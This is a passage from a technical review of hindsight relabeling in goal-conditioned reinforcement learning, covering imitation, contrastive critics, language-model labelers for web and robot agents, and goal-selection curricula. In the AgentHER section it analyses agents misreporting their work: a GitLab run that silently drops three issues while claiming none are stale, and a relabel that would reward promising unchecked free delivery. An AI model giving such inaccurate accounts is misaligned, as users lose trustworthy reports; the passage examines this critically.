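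If only one goal matters, the remedy is to command only that goal while collecting data. With no other goals to average over, each round multiplies the odds of b over a by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The success rate on A rises from 0.757 to 0.806 to 0.841 over successive rounds and approaches 0.9.

For several goals, the researchers train a second network, π_N(a | s), to imitate all recorded actions regardless of the goal. The new policy is then

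π_new(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s, g) × π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s)

Dividing by π_N cancels the average and leaves only the improvement. In the two-action example, success on A rises exactly as it does when A is the only command, while success on B rises from 0.433 to 0.485 and then to 0.497.

This correction improved performance by a median of only 3% on the five tasks that Ghosh and colleagues had used. The median improvement was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the distribution of actions in those tasks, and 62% when they skewed the distribution of goals. They suggest that the original tasks may have been accidentally easy because their data were close to uniform. That would explain why GCSL did so well in 2019 despite a flaw that appears even with only two actions.

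### How much noise imitation tolerates

Ghosh and colleagues had offered two guarantees for GCSL. The more general one is a lower bound on J(π), the probability of being at the commanded goal at the end of an episode of T steps:

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C

J_GCSL is the sum of log-probabilities that training maximizes, C is a constant, and α is the largest difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. The bound can be very loose. With 50 steps, the term with α is 9,800α², which exceeds 1, the highest possible value of J, once α passes about 0.01. Raising a lower bound on J also doesn't guarantee that J will rise.

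The other guarantee is much stronger but holds only in deterministic environments. If the data include every action in every situation, the policy that best fits the data is also the best at reaching goals.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) prove in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* that no similar result holds when outcomes are random. If two goals require different final actions in some state, and every action there has some chance of reaching either goal, the policies that GCSL or upside-down learning produces can't converge to the best one, even with unlimited data.

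Their demonstration has two goals and two actions. Each action reaches its matching goal with probability 0.6 and the other goal with probability 0.4. The best policy always takes the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time. If training starts from that policy, pooling the data from both commands makes the two actions equally common. After one round of training on the relabeled data, the agent takes the matching action with probability only 0.6. Its success rate drops to 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and stays there, so it has lost four-fifths of its advantage over chance.

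With less noise, the loss is much smaller. If each action reaches its own goal 99% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.980, compared with a best possible 0.99. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, in environments with finitely many states, imitation finds the best policy if the environment is deterministic and stays close to it if the environment is close enough to deterministic. For an unlimited number of rounds, the proofs cover two special cases and a variant that mixes some random behavior into the policy after each round. In other noisy environments, a tiny change in the probabilities can cause a sudden jump in the agent's success rate.

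Imitation is also limited to actions that have already led to the goal. As Lei and colleagues point out, it provides no guidance in states from which the agent has never reached that goal.

### Predicting where an action leads

*Contrastive reinforcement learning* uses the same records, but to train a critic. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues train a network to distinguish states that followed an action from states that did not.

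The program draws a state s and an action a from the replay buffer. It pairs them with a state that came later in the same episode, choosing the delay at random so that a delay of t steps has a probability proportional to γ^t. This is a genuine pair. It also pairs s and a with a later state from some other randomly chosen step, which makes a random pair. The critic gives each pair a score f(s, a, g), and training maximizes

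log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

Here g⁺ is the genuine later state and g⁻ is the random one. The function σ(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)) turns the score into an estimated probability that the pair is genuine. The program never calculates a reward.

The score turns out to rank actions by how likely they are to reach the goal, which follows in three steps. First, consider all the pairs with the same s, a and g. Genuine ones occur in proportion to p(g | s, a), the probability that g is the later state after this action, and random ones in proportion to p(g), the overall frequency of g. The program draws equal numbers of both kinds, so the best possible estimate is the genuine share:

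σ(f) = p(g | s, a) / [p(g | s, a) + p(g)]

Next, the definition of σ implies that e^f is the estimated probability divided by its complement. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

f(s, a, g) = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g)

When an agent chooses an action, its goal is already fixed, so log p(g) is the same for every action. The action with the highest score is therefore the one with the highest p(g | s, a).

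In the two-action example, suppose the agent has taken each action equally often. Then 70% of all outcomes are A. Every 100 uses of b give 90 genuine pairs with A and 70 random ones, so the score is log(90/70) = 0.25. For a, it is log(50/70) = −0.34. With B as the goal, a scores 0.51 and b scores −1.10. After a single round, an agent that takes the action with the higher score follows the best policy, choosing b for A and a for B. However, the scores can't be used to compare goals. Taking a for B scores higher than taking b for A, although it succeeds only half the time, because B is the rarer outcome.

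Both attempts that reach g and attempts that miss it affect the score, so this method avoids the hindsight bias of Q-learning with HER. Pooling still affects it, because the critic learns from episodes with many different commands. Suppose a door leads to g only if the agent turns left behind it. The policy for g always turns left, but the policies for nine other goals go through the same door and turn right. If the program commands all ten goals equally often, only one passage in ten leads to g. The critic would then prefer a slide that ends at g three times in ten, even though the policy for g would reach it through the door every time.

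Eysenbach and colleagues can guarantee improvement, up to a small error, if the program discards episodes that would have been much more likely or much less likely under the hindsight goal than under the commanded one. This filter sometimes made performance worse, so they left it out of their main experiments.

In those experiments, contrastive learning beat HER and relabeled imitation on most tasks. It was the only method that learned from position data to move an object from one bin to another, the hardest manipulation task. The researchers also tested it on fixed recordings of a simulated four-legged robot in mazes, with some imitation added to the policy's training. In the two largest mazes, it scored 48.6 and 54.1, compared with 32.4 and 36.9 for relabeled imitation alone.

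### A thousand layers

Networks for reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers, while those for language and images can have hundreds. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found that contrastive learning can make use of far more depth. They trained simulated robots on ten tasks and counted how many of the 1,000 steps in an episode the robot spent near its goal:

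| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: push an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Arm: pick an object from a bin | 38 | 219 |
| Four-legged robot: big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid: reach a goal | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid: U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid: big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. With a four-layer network, the humanoid fell over or threw itself toward the target, and with 16 layers it walked. In the U-shaped maze, a network with 256 layers learned to vault over the wall. Results there kept improving as the critic grew to 1,024 layers, although the researchers limited the policy network to 512 because training broke down with more.

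The deep networks outperformed HER, GCSL and the other methods on eight of the ten tasks. The exceptions were the two humanoid mazes, where SAC without relabeling learned faster at first and the deep contrastive agents caught up with it but did not surpass it. Extra depth did not improve HER, and it helped relabeled imitation on only one task. Adding layers also lengthened training, which in the U-shaped maze took about 3 hours with four layers and 134 hours with 1,024.

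To find out why depth helps, Wang and colleagues let one network control the robot while a deep and a shallow network both learned from the data it collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when a deep network collected the data, but both did poorly when a shallow network collected it. A more powerful network can learn more from accidents, but only if they occur during data collection. Results on three fixed data sets seemed similar, with extra depth slightly improving performance on one and sharply reducing it on the other two.

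By May 2026, there was another candidate besides contrastive learning for this kind of scaling. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that even 64-layer contrastive agents struggle with complex tasks that require long plans. It proposes another objective that needs no reward and explicitly encourages the agent to stay at the goal after reaching it, and tests this objective with 32 layers on the same set of tasks.

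### What takes the place of the reward

Without a reward, the choice of loss and data determines whether an agent learns to reach a goal or to stay there. Suppose one route passes through the goal at step 2 without stopping, while another arrives at step 5 and stays. GCSL trains the agent to take the fast route if the command allows two steps, and the slow one if it allows ten. Contrastive learning has no deadline and counts every later visit to the goal, weighted by γ^t. With γ at 0.9, the fast route scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the slow one 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶ + … = 5.9, so the agent takes the slow one. If the program drew only the first arrival at each state as a genuine pair, the agent would take the fast route instead.

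The designer still has to decide which parts of a state count as a goal. In most of the contrastive experiments of 2022, goals were whole states or images, but for a four-legged robot in a maze, the goal was only the robot's position on the floor. The designer also chooses how often to command each goal, which can affect what the agent learns. In the two-action example, commanding B less often would change what an agent trained by imitation learns to do for A.

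In their work on imitation, Eysenbach and colleagues show that choosing labels can amount to choosing a reward. For any reward between 0 and 1, the program labels each state the agent visits a success with a probability equal to its reward, and a failure otherwise. A state with a reward of 0.3, for example, has a 30% chance of being labeled a success on each visit. If the program always commands success and trains the policy to imitate the actions that led to states with that label, the result is identical to *reward-weighted regression*, an established method that copies past actions in proportion to the reward they earned.

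Ordinary relabeling has no failure label. The same researchers tested whether treating some states as failures at every goal would work better. This worsened performance when data were scarce, because the agent had fewer examples to imitate, but improved it when data were plentiful.

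## Describing outcomes in words

When goals are positions, a short piece of code can turn any state into the goal it achieved, but no such formula exists when goals are sentences. Suppose someone tells a robot in a simulated room to pick up the red ball, and it picks up the blue key. A person can see that "pick up the blue key" would have been the right instruction, but the program has only the images, the actions and a reward of zero.

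Relabeling this episode requires a *labeler*, which is an achieved-goal map that returns sentences, and a success test that takes them as input. In *ETHER*, Denamganaï, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) point out that HER assumes both functions are given, and that a program that learns them alongside the policy can learn useless ones. A labeler that returns "pick up the grey box" for every state teaches the agent at most one instruction. A success test that always returns 1 gives every step the same reward, so the agent can't tell which actions helped.

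### Learning to label from scratch

*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and Strub, 2019) trains a labeler on the agent's own successes. When the agent carries out an instruction, the environment confirms it, which gives a correct pair of a state and an instruction. A network learns from these pairs to write instructions for states. The program then uses the network to relabel failed episodes and stores them with a positive reward. The paper tests this method in BabyAI, a simulated world with simple English-like instructions.

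The method doesn't need a person to write labels, but the labeler can't learn until the agent succeeds by chance. An agent that picks up objects at random in a small room will sometimes pick up the right one. An agent acting at random in a task as hard as the 40-bit problem would almost never succeed, and that is the kind of task that most needs relabeling.

Denamganaï and colleagues tried to remove this dependence with a guessing game between two networks. The speaker receives an image from the agent's experience and describes it with a string of symbols. The listener receives this description and 65 images, and has to pick the speaker's image or answer that none of them fits. After training, the speaker supplies the labels and the listener tests for success. A state satisfies a description if the listener scores their match above the answer "none".

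Perfect play in this game provably rules out both useless solutions, because the speaker must describe every image differently and the listener must reject wrong images. But a different description for every image makes poor instructions, because an instruction like "Pick up the blue ball" has to cover every state in which the agent holds the blue ball.

The networks also develop their own language, which differs from the language of the agent's commands. Training brings the two closer by using the fact that an agent told to "pick up the blue ball" tends to see blue things and balls. It pulls the internal code for each word in the command toward the images from that episode and pushes the codes for other words away.

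This worked only partly. The speaker mentioned a color that was in view for 24.8% of test images and a shape for 16.0%, and it never got both right for the same object. After a million observations, the agents had these success rates at picking up the right object:

| Agent | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No relabeling | 58.0% | 4.1 |
| HER with hand-written labels, including descriptions of the surroundings | 61.7% | 3.9 |
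| Learned speaker and listener | 67.7% | 4.6 |
| HER with hand-written labels for picked-up objects only | 74.4% | 6.8 |

With errors of this size, the gain from the learned functions could be due to chance. If it is real, accurate labels can't be the main reason for it. When the agent in the second row held nothing, its labels were sentences such as "wall in front, blue box on the right". These were always correct, but they resembled no instruction in the task and seem to have helped very little.

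### One failed search, three descriptions

Pretrained language models can now do both jobs. Since they can describe almost any outcome, the difficulty is now choosing a good label.

Suppose that a user asks a web agent to find a supplier who sells a certain part for less than $10. The agent checks seven suppliers and reports the cheapest, which charges $10.40. The attempt has failed, and a language model might propose any of these requests in place of the original:

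| New request | Does the run satisfy it? | What imitating the run would teach |
|---|---|---|
| Compare these seven suppliers and name the cheapest | Yes | To check every price before choosing |
| Open a supplier's website | Yes, trivially | To answer a one-step request with a long search |
| Find the cheapest supplier with free delivery | No, the agent never looked at delivery | To promise free delivery without checking |

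The false request does the most obvious harm, since it rewards the agent for making things up. The trivial one is harder to filter out because it contains no error. Almost any run would satisfy it, including one that opened a single page and stopped, so it gives very little information about what this run did well. A request can also be accurate and specific but useless because nobody would ask for it, as with "open seven suppliers' websites in alphabetical order".

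Even the best of the three leaves out the price limit, so the agent can't learn from it to report that nothing meets the user's condition.

### Rewriting the requests of web agents

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, built a procedure for producing requests of the first kind from failed runs:

1. The program sorts the failures by type. It discards runs that contain nothing usable, such as crashes, and runs with serious errors, such as invented observations. The others get a weight between 0.3 and 1.
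2. It lists what the agent achieved, using only facts that appear in the record.
3. GPT-4o-mini turns the list into a request that a real user might make, about as complex as the original, and rates its own confidence that the run fulfills it.
4. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from another company, compares the request with the full run and gives a second rating. If both ratings reach a threshold, the program keeps the pair. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini can try again, up to three times in all.
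5. The program trains an agent on the accepted pairs.

If no attempt passes both models' checks, the program may keep one that GPT-4o-mini rated slightly below the threshold, without having the other model check it.

The agent first learns to imitate each run when given the new request. *Direct preference optimization*, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse examples, then makes the run more likely under the new request relative to the original one. This second step serves a similar purpose to the unrelabeled transitions in HER, because it preserves the information that the run didn't give the user what they wanted. Leaving this step out lowered the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

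The main test used WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on shopping sites, forums and similar websites. Ding collected runs on 612 of them and kept the other 200 for testing. GPT-3.5-turbo, a deliberately weak model, supplied 3,000 failed runs and 500 successful ones, and 2,144 of the failures passed the filter. A second test used ToolBench, in which agents call online tools, with 5,000 failures and 2,000 successes. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, one of four models that Ding trained, were:

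| Training data | WebArena | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 44.6% |
| Failed runs with their original requests | 13.9% | 54.8% |
| Successful runs | 17.8% | 61.2% |
| Successful runs plus a memory of useful workflows | 22.4% | 66.4% |
| Successful runs plus relabeled failures | 26.5% | 72.6% |

Relabeling improved all four models by 7.6 to 11.4 points over training on successes alone. Processing the 3,000 WebArena failures cost $2.98 and took 26 minutes. Repeating the procedure with runs from the improved agent brought smaller gains, from 26.5% to 27.9% and then 28.2%. A smaller share of the new failures passed the filter each time.

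In one control experiment, the program gave failed runs random requests instead of suitable ones, and the agent still reached 20.4% on WebArena, more than with successes alone. Part of the gain may therefore come from seeing more examples of how to operate a website, even when the requests don't match them. Suitable requests account for the remaining 6.1 points.

### Two judges and three missing issues

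Three doctoral students checked the labels by reading samples of runs with their new requests, without seeing the original requests or the models' ratings. They judged 97.1% of the accepted pairs valid for WebArena and 96.0% for ToolBench. When only GPT-4o-mini rated the pairs, the figure for WebArena was 94.1%. The benefit of the second model is uncertain because the samples were small, with about four errors in 137 pairs when both models rated them and about ten in 169 when only GPT-4o-mini did.

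Filtering by confidence matters more. Without it, 15.0% of the labels were wrong and the success rate fell from 26.5% to 22.3%. The filter also wastes data, since the students judged 38.7% of the WebArena pairs it rejected to be valid.

One of Ding's examples shows how both models can miss an error. A user wanted a list of their open issues on GitLab, a site for software projects, that had not been updated in 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues. It then kept only the eight that had been updated in the last 30 days and reported that there were eight open issues, none of them stale. The new request was for all the user's open issues, with their labels and dates, and the two models accepted it with ratings of 0.86 and 0.91.

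The agent saw all 11 issues, so the record supports everything in the request. But it counted only eight in its final answer, so an agent that imitates this run learns to leave issues out of a list that should be complete. The difference also suggests that three issues were stale, and those were the ones the user had originally wanted. Yet according to the description of the failure, no issue met the condition.

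### Attempting the new task

A more direct way to check a new request is to give it to the agent. Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improving Language Agents through BREW* for agents that consult a written knowledge base. Language models use past runs to write how-to advice, which the agents look up later, while the agents' networks stay unchanged.

For a sample of failed runs, a language model summarizes what the agent did and writes a task that this behavior would solve. The agent then attempts that task from the beginning, which turns the hindsight goal into a commanded goal. About half of the originally failed runs become successes this way. If the first outcome was luck, the second attempt will often fail, so the retry gives some protection against hindsight bias as well as bad descriptions.

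The successes also change what goes into the knowledge base. A failed run produces warnings about what doesn't work, whereas a successful run with much the same behavior produces advice about what to do. With the researchers' best method for building the knowledge base, relabeling had these effects on success rates:

| Test | Without relabeling | With relabeling |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer tasks, o3 agent | 56.8% | 61.7% |
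| Desktop computer tasks, GPT-5.2 agent | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| Customer service with tools | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| Spreadsheets | 46.8% | 48.5% |

The program relabeled only about ten runs on the desktop tasks, so the gains there are surprisingly large. But the version with relabeling also had more practice, and building its knowledge base took about 40% more calls to language models. A fairer comparison would give the version without relabeling the same number of extra attempts at unrelated new tasks.

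### Naming what a robot did

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, relabel a robot's attempts while its policy is still training. The policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. After learning from demonstrations, it improves through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method that compares several attempts at the same instruction. In simulation, each group had eight attempts. An attempt with reward R gets the *advantage*

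A = (R − μ) / (σ + δ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions from attempts with positive advantages more likely, and those from attempts with negative advantages less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing.

The relabeling applies to groups of eight attempts with a mean reward below 0.8. The program picks one failed attempt at random and shows the video to a vision-language model, along with a list of the objects in the scene. If the gripper touched nothing, the model should answer "Nothing", and the program doesn't relabel the group. Otherwise, the model writes an instruction of fewer than 20 words that describes what the robot did. In separate queries, it then judges all the attempts against this instruction. A success earns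 1, a failure 0 and an "unsure" verdict 0.5.

Suppose the command was "put the green container in the bowl" and all eight attempts failed, but one of them put a roll of tape in the bowl. The new instruction is "put the tape in the bowl". If two attempts satisfy it, one is unclear and five fail, the mean reward is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The advantages are about 1.6 for the successes, 0.4 for the unclear attempt and −0.7 for the failures. In this case, the unsure verdict still pushes the policy toward the unclear attempt, though less strongly than a success would.

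Judging the whole group gives some protection that imitation lacks. If an instruction is so trivial that all eight attempts satisfy it, the rewards are equal and the advantages are 0. The same happens if the model invents an achievement and then correctly finds that no attempt accomplished it. The comparison should also reduce hindsight bias, because the outcome of only one attempt determined the goal. If an action leads to that outcome one time in four, the expected share of successes in the group is (1 + 7 × 0.25) / 8, or about 34%, compared with 100% if each attempt were relabeled with its own outcome.

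The exact correction for the change of instruction would be the importance weights of Rauber and colleagues, but over this many steps, the products of ratios become useless. Their median was 1.9 × 10⁻¹², and 16.6% were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. Xu and colleagues therefore use only the ratio for the current step:

π(a | o, new instruction) ÷ π_old(a | o, commanded instruction)

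where o is what the robot observes and π_old is the policy that made the attempt. The median of this ratio was 0.94. It ignores how the new instruction would have changed earlier steps, which makes it biased, but the exact correction did worse in practice than GRPO without any relabeling.

The tests used LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark, with tasks that had familiar scenes but unfamiliar instructions. With relabeling, the policy performed as well after six training steps as GRPO did after about 30. Rewarding progress toward the original command worked less well than the new method, and so did imitating relabeled attempts. On one group of tasks, imitation had a success rate of 1.5% after 20 steps, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for the new method.

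Before this training, the policy on a physical robot arm never put the green container in the bowl, often because it grasped the tape regardless of the command. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56% of the time with relabeling and 22% with GRPO alone. Each result comes from one training run.

Xu and colleagues don't report what share of the labels was correct, but they provide indirect evidence that the labels matter. In one task, the robot at first always failed to close a microwave. The labels for its failures included "pull the microwave door open", the opposite of the command. Training with such labels eventually raised its success rate to 94%, presumably because the robot learned what the words for the microwave and its door meant. When the researchers shuffled the labels between groups and left everything else unchanged, the success rate was 0%.

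Removing the list of objects, the "Nothing" answer or the "unsure" verdict also made the method less effective. Without the "Nothing" answer, attempts in which the robot touched no object became false examples of success. Some errors remain even with all three. In one case, the command was to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the attempt was mislabeled as pouring the wine into the bowl.

### Describing a route

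The labels above mostly describe the result of an attempt, but an instruction can also specify the route, as in "go past the sofa and turn left into the kitchen". Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, generate labels of this kind for an agent that moves through simulated buildings. If the agent takes a wrong turn, a vision-language model uses the images to describe the whole route, including the detour. One human-written instruction, paired with its route, serves as an example of style. The agent then learns to imitate both its own route under the new description and an expert's actions under the original instruction.

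The program weights each description by how well it fits the images, rather than accepting or rejecting it. One part of the score compares the sentence with the average of all the images. The other looks for images that match the landmarks in the sentence, such as "sofa". This should lower the weight of a description that mentions a sofa the agent never saw. But neither part depends on the order of the images, so the score would be the same if the agent had walked the route backward. A description with the right landmarks in the wrong order could therefore keep a high weight.

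### Goals that people already have words for

Language models learn to describe outcomes from text that people wrote, so they tend to propose goals that people already have words for. The prompts reinforce this. Ding's prompt requires a plausible user request in the style of the original, and the robot prompt requires short, general names for objects.

These restrictions help exclude goals that nobody would ask for, but they also exclude outcomes that have no name. Suppose a robot frees a jammed drawer by an odd combination of pushing and twisting. The label will probably be "open the drawer", which doesn't distinguish this technique from an ordinary pull. With numerical goals, a program can command an exact gripper position and angle, even if nobody has ever had a reason to describe that combination.

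Relabeling in words can still add goals that were missing from the training data. When Ding grouped the WebArena requests into 18 types, the successful runs covered 11 and the relabeled ones covered 14. The additions included comparing price ranges and searching across several sites. These are ordinary things for a person to want, which bears on whether such goals can count as the agent's own.

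## Choosing what to try next

Relabeling only determines what an agent learns from an attempt it has already made, whether the labels are coordinates or sentences. A separate process has to choose the next goal, and in HER the program draws it at random.

Training therefore involves two sets of goals, which can differ greatly. The range of hindsight goals grows as the agent explores, while the commanded goals come from a rule the designer wrote.

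### A target that stays out of reach

Suppose a wheeled robot starts in the middle of a large floor, and the program always commands a spot 5 m to the north. The policy hasn't yet learned to reach that spot, and by chance it tends to drive the robot east. Successive episodes end 1 m, 2 m and 3 m from the start. Relabeling turns all of them into successes, so the robot learns to reach any point on a strip of floor that grows from 1 m to 3 m long. But the newest hindsight goals are √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8 m, from the target, further than the robot was at the start.

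The network may still generalize from driving east to driving north, and HER's implicit curriculum depends on such generalization, but it can be very slow. In *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (2019), Ren, Dong and colleagues changed the pushing task so that the box always started on one side of the table and the targets lay along a line 30 cm away. With ordinary HER, the hindsight goals stayed near the box's starting position for many rounds of training.

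In *Hindsight Planner*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe the same difficulty with a toy ant that has learned to reach any point within 10 cm. If the program sets a goal 50 cm away, the ant may know roughly which way to go, but it searches a wide area because it is unsure of the exact direction. They add a second network that learns from past episodes which places the agent passed through on its way to where it ended up. Given a distant target, this network proposes a few subgoals along the way. The agent pursues these one at a time, and each is close enough for the ant to head for it fairly accurately.

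### Rules for commanding goals

The simplest rule is to draw goals from a fixed distribution, as in the original HER experiments. The agent then practices exactly the goals that matter to the designer, but if they are all far away, it spends every episode on a goal the policy can't yet reach. The designer can add easier goals by hand, which requires knowing what they are. In their main experiments, Matthews and colleagues avoided goals the agent had no chance of reaching by using only goals it had already met.

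*Hindsight Goal Generation* (HGG), the method of Ren and colleagues, commands goals that the agent has already achieved and that lie close to the desired ones. Before each round of episodes, the program draws 50 or 100 desired goals from the designer's distribution. It then searches past episodes for an achieved goal to stand in for each of them. If ĝ is the desired goal and h is an achieved goal from an episode that began in state s₀, the program looks for a low value of

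distance(ĝ, h) − V(s₀, h) / L

Here V(s₀, h) is the expected discounted reward under the current policy when the agent starts in s₀ with h as its goal. Rewards are −1 until the agent succeeds, so V is more negative for harder goals, and subtracting it raises the score. The constant L sets how much difficulty counts relative to distance. Another term penalizes episodes that began in a different position from the agent's current starting position.

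Suppose the target is 30 cm from the box, and L makes one unit of value count as much as 1 cm:

| What happened in a past episode | Distance left to the target | V | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm nudged the box | 25 cm | −3 | 28 |
| The arm pushed the box halfway | 15 cm | −8 | 23 |
| A lucky blow sent the box most of the way | 5 cm | −25 | 30 |

The program selects the halfway point as the policy's next goal. The place where the lucky blow sent the box is closer to the target, but the policy can't reach it reliably. If practice later raises that place's value from −25 to −12, its score falls to 17 and the program selects it next.

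Ren and colleagues assume that the values of two goals differ by at most L times the distance between them. Under this assumption, if a goal's score is 23, the value for the target is at least −23, so choosing the lowest score gives the highest lower bound. The program also takes at most one goal from each past episode, because otherwise all the chosen goals might come from a single attempt.

In their experiments, the commanded goals moved steadily across the table toward the targets. HGG did much better than HER on four of eight robot tasks and about equally well on the others, which were either too easy or too hard to show a difference. It also beat a rule that commands goals of *intermediate difficulty*, even though the researchers gave that rule exact information about which goals qualified. A goal qualifies if the agent's success rate on it lies between a lower and an upper limit.

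HGG's weak point is its measure of distance. In a version of the pushing task with a wall between the box and the target, straight-line distance favors goals right against the wall. Learning was much faster when the researchers instead defined distance along a path around the wall. Lai and colleagues object that such a distance works like a shaped reward, which can lead an agent into a dead end.

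Another rule, which needs no target, is to command *rarely reached states*, on the assumption that they lie at the edge of what the agent knows. Suppose a robot's record contains 1,000 states, of which 900 are in the room where it starts, 90 in a corridor and 10 in a room beyond. If the program picked states from the record at random, it would command the far room 1% of the time. If it instead divides each state's weight by the number of recorded states in the same area, it commands each area a third of the time. The robot then practices reaching the far room more often, and exploring from there may take it somewhere new.

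However, a state can also be rare because reaching it takes luck. If a door opens at random once in a hundred attempts, the robot will rarely reach the room behind it, however well it drives, so the program keeps sending it there. Counting visits can't identify the random or unachievable parts of the world, which a successful explorer should ignore, according to *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022).

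### Practicing what is improving

*Learning progress* is the rate at which an agent's success at a goal is changing. A program can use it to command the goals where practice is currently making the most difference. Suppose a robot arm has three goals, and the program compares the last 20 attempts at each with the 20 before:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Progress | Share of commands |
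|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the box | 95% | 95% | 0 | 7% |
| Push the box to a mark | 30% | 55% | 0.25 | 73% |
| Lift the box | 0% | 5% | 0.05 | 20% |

In this example, the program picks a goal at random in 20% of episodes and divides the rest among the goals in proportion to progress. Pushing gets 0.2/3 + 0.8 × 0.25/0.30, or 73% of episodes. Once the arm pushes well, its success rate levels off and the program assigns most episodes to lifting. If the arm meanwhile got worse at touching the box, a rule that counts declines as well as gains would also give it more practice at touching.

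Some goals must be chosen at random because the agent shows no progress on a goal it has never reached, whether that goal is impossible or only hard. The success rates must also come from commanded goals, not hindsight goals.

Learning progress handles luck better than the other rules do. If the goal is to make a coin land heads up, the success rate stays at 50%, so a rule that prefers intermediate difficulty would keep commanding this goal even though its true learning progress is zero. With 20 attempts in each group, however, the two measured success rates still differ by chance by about 0.13 on average, which is half the progress on pushing in the table. Groups of 200 reduce this to about 0.04, but the program then takes longer to detect real improvement.

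### Agents that generate their own goals

An agent that follows such a rule can train without anyone telling it which goal to try next. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Colas, Karch and colleagues use *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", for agents that generate their own goals and learning signals. An agent that practices only the goals someone else provides is not autotelic, even if it can reach many of them.

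*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes such an agent as having a goal-conditioned policy, a function that calculates the reward for each goal, and a distribution from which it draws a goal at the start of every episode. Nobody intervenes during training, but a designer wrote that distribution or the rule for updating it. With learning progress, for example, the designer chose how many attempts to compare and how often to pick a goal at random. The designer also decided, more fundamentally, that improvement is a reason to practice.

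According to Teodorescu and Yuan, selecting goals this way can produce a curriculum that moves from easy goals to hard ones until the agent has mastered every skill it can learn. The arm described in the table would progress from touching to pushing to lifting without a preset schedule. It would do so by following a formula, and whether that amounts to a drive remains an open question.

### One hard goal in every episode

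All of these rules except the fixed distribution use easier or more familiar goals as steps toward harder ones. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) found that an agent can sometimes learn to reach a hard goal without such steps. They gave the agent the same hard goal in every episode, such as a peg inside a narrow hole, and provided no rewards, demonstrations or subgoals.

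The agent was always given the same command, but it learned by contrastive reinforcement learning, so its policy still trained on many different goals from the record.

The researchers measured the difficulty of each task by letting a simulated agent act at random. They then counted how many episodes their own agents needed before the first success, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Random actions | Hard goal in every episode |
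|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | No success in 600,000 episodes | First success after 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | No success in 600,000 episodes | First success after 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | No success in 600,000 episodes | First success after 15,895 |
| Reach a target in a spiral maze | No success in 400,000 episodes | First success after 11,724 |

Simple skills appeared well before these successes. When Liu and colleagues replayed saved versions of the agents, they saw the robot arm first move its gripper to different places, then nudge and slide the object, and then pick it up. The arm also did things with no obvious use, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over or knocking the peg against the box. In the bin task, the final agent from one run slid the block against a wall and flicked it across, while the final agent from another lifted it and gently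 dropped it. As the agents became reliable, they moved the objects to fewer new places.

The same algorithm did worse on all four tasks when trained on easy, medium and hard goals that people had chosen. This goes against the advice from the 2017 experiments with HER to train on many goals even if only one matters.

But the result depends on the learning method. With the same single goal, soft actor-critic almost never succeeded, with either HER or a reward for getting closer. A method that generates subgoals halfway to the target succeeded only in the maze. Always commanding the hardest goal is therefore not a general fix for the limits of hindsight relabeling.

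Liu and colleagues also tested whether their agents did well only because they specialized in one goal. They kept the commands the same but trained the policy on the hard goal alone, and the policy did worse. Changing the critic hurt performance more. In the original design, one part of the critic encodes the state and action, another encodes the goal, and the score depends on how well the two codes match. When they replaced this with a single network that took everything as input, the agents no longer explored effectively. The researchers concluded that the codes were guiding exploration, but couldn't explain how.

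### How a distant goal can guide exploration

A year later, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They argue that the agent follows a hidden reward for reaching states that resemble the goal. A state resembles the goal when the critic assigns the two similar codes, and at first this similarity has little to do with distance or appearance.

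If ψ(s) is the code for a state and φ(s, a) is the code for a state and action, the policy picks the action with the highest value of φ(s, a) · ψ(g). Training pushes φ(s, a) toward the average code of the states that follow the action. To the extent that it succeeds,

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = average of ψ(later state) · ψ(g)

so the best action is the one whose later states have codes most like the goal's.

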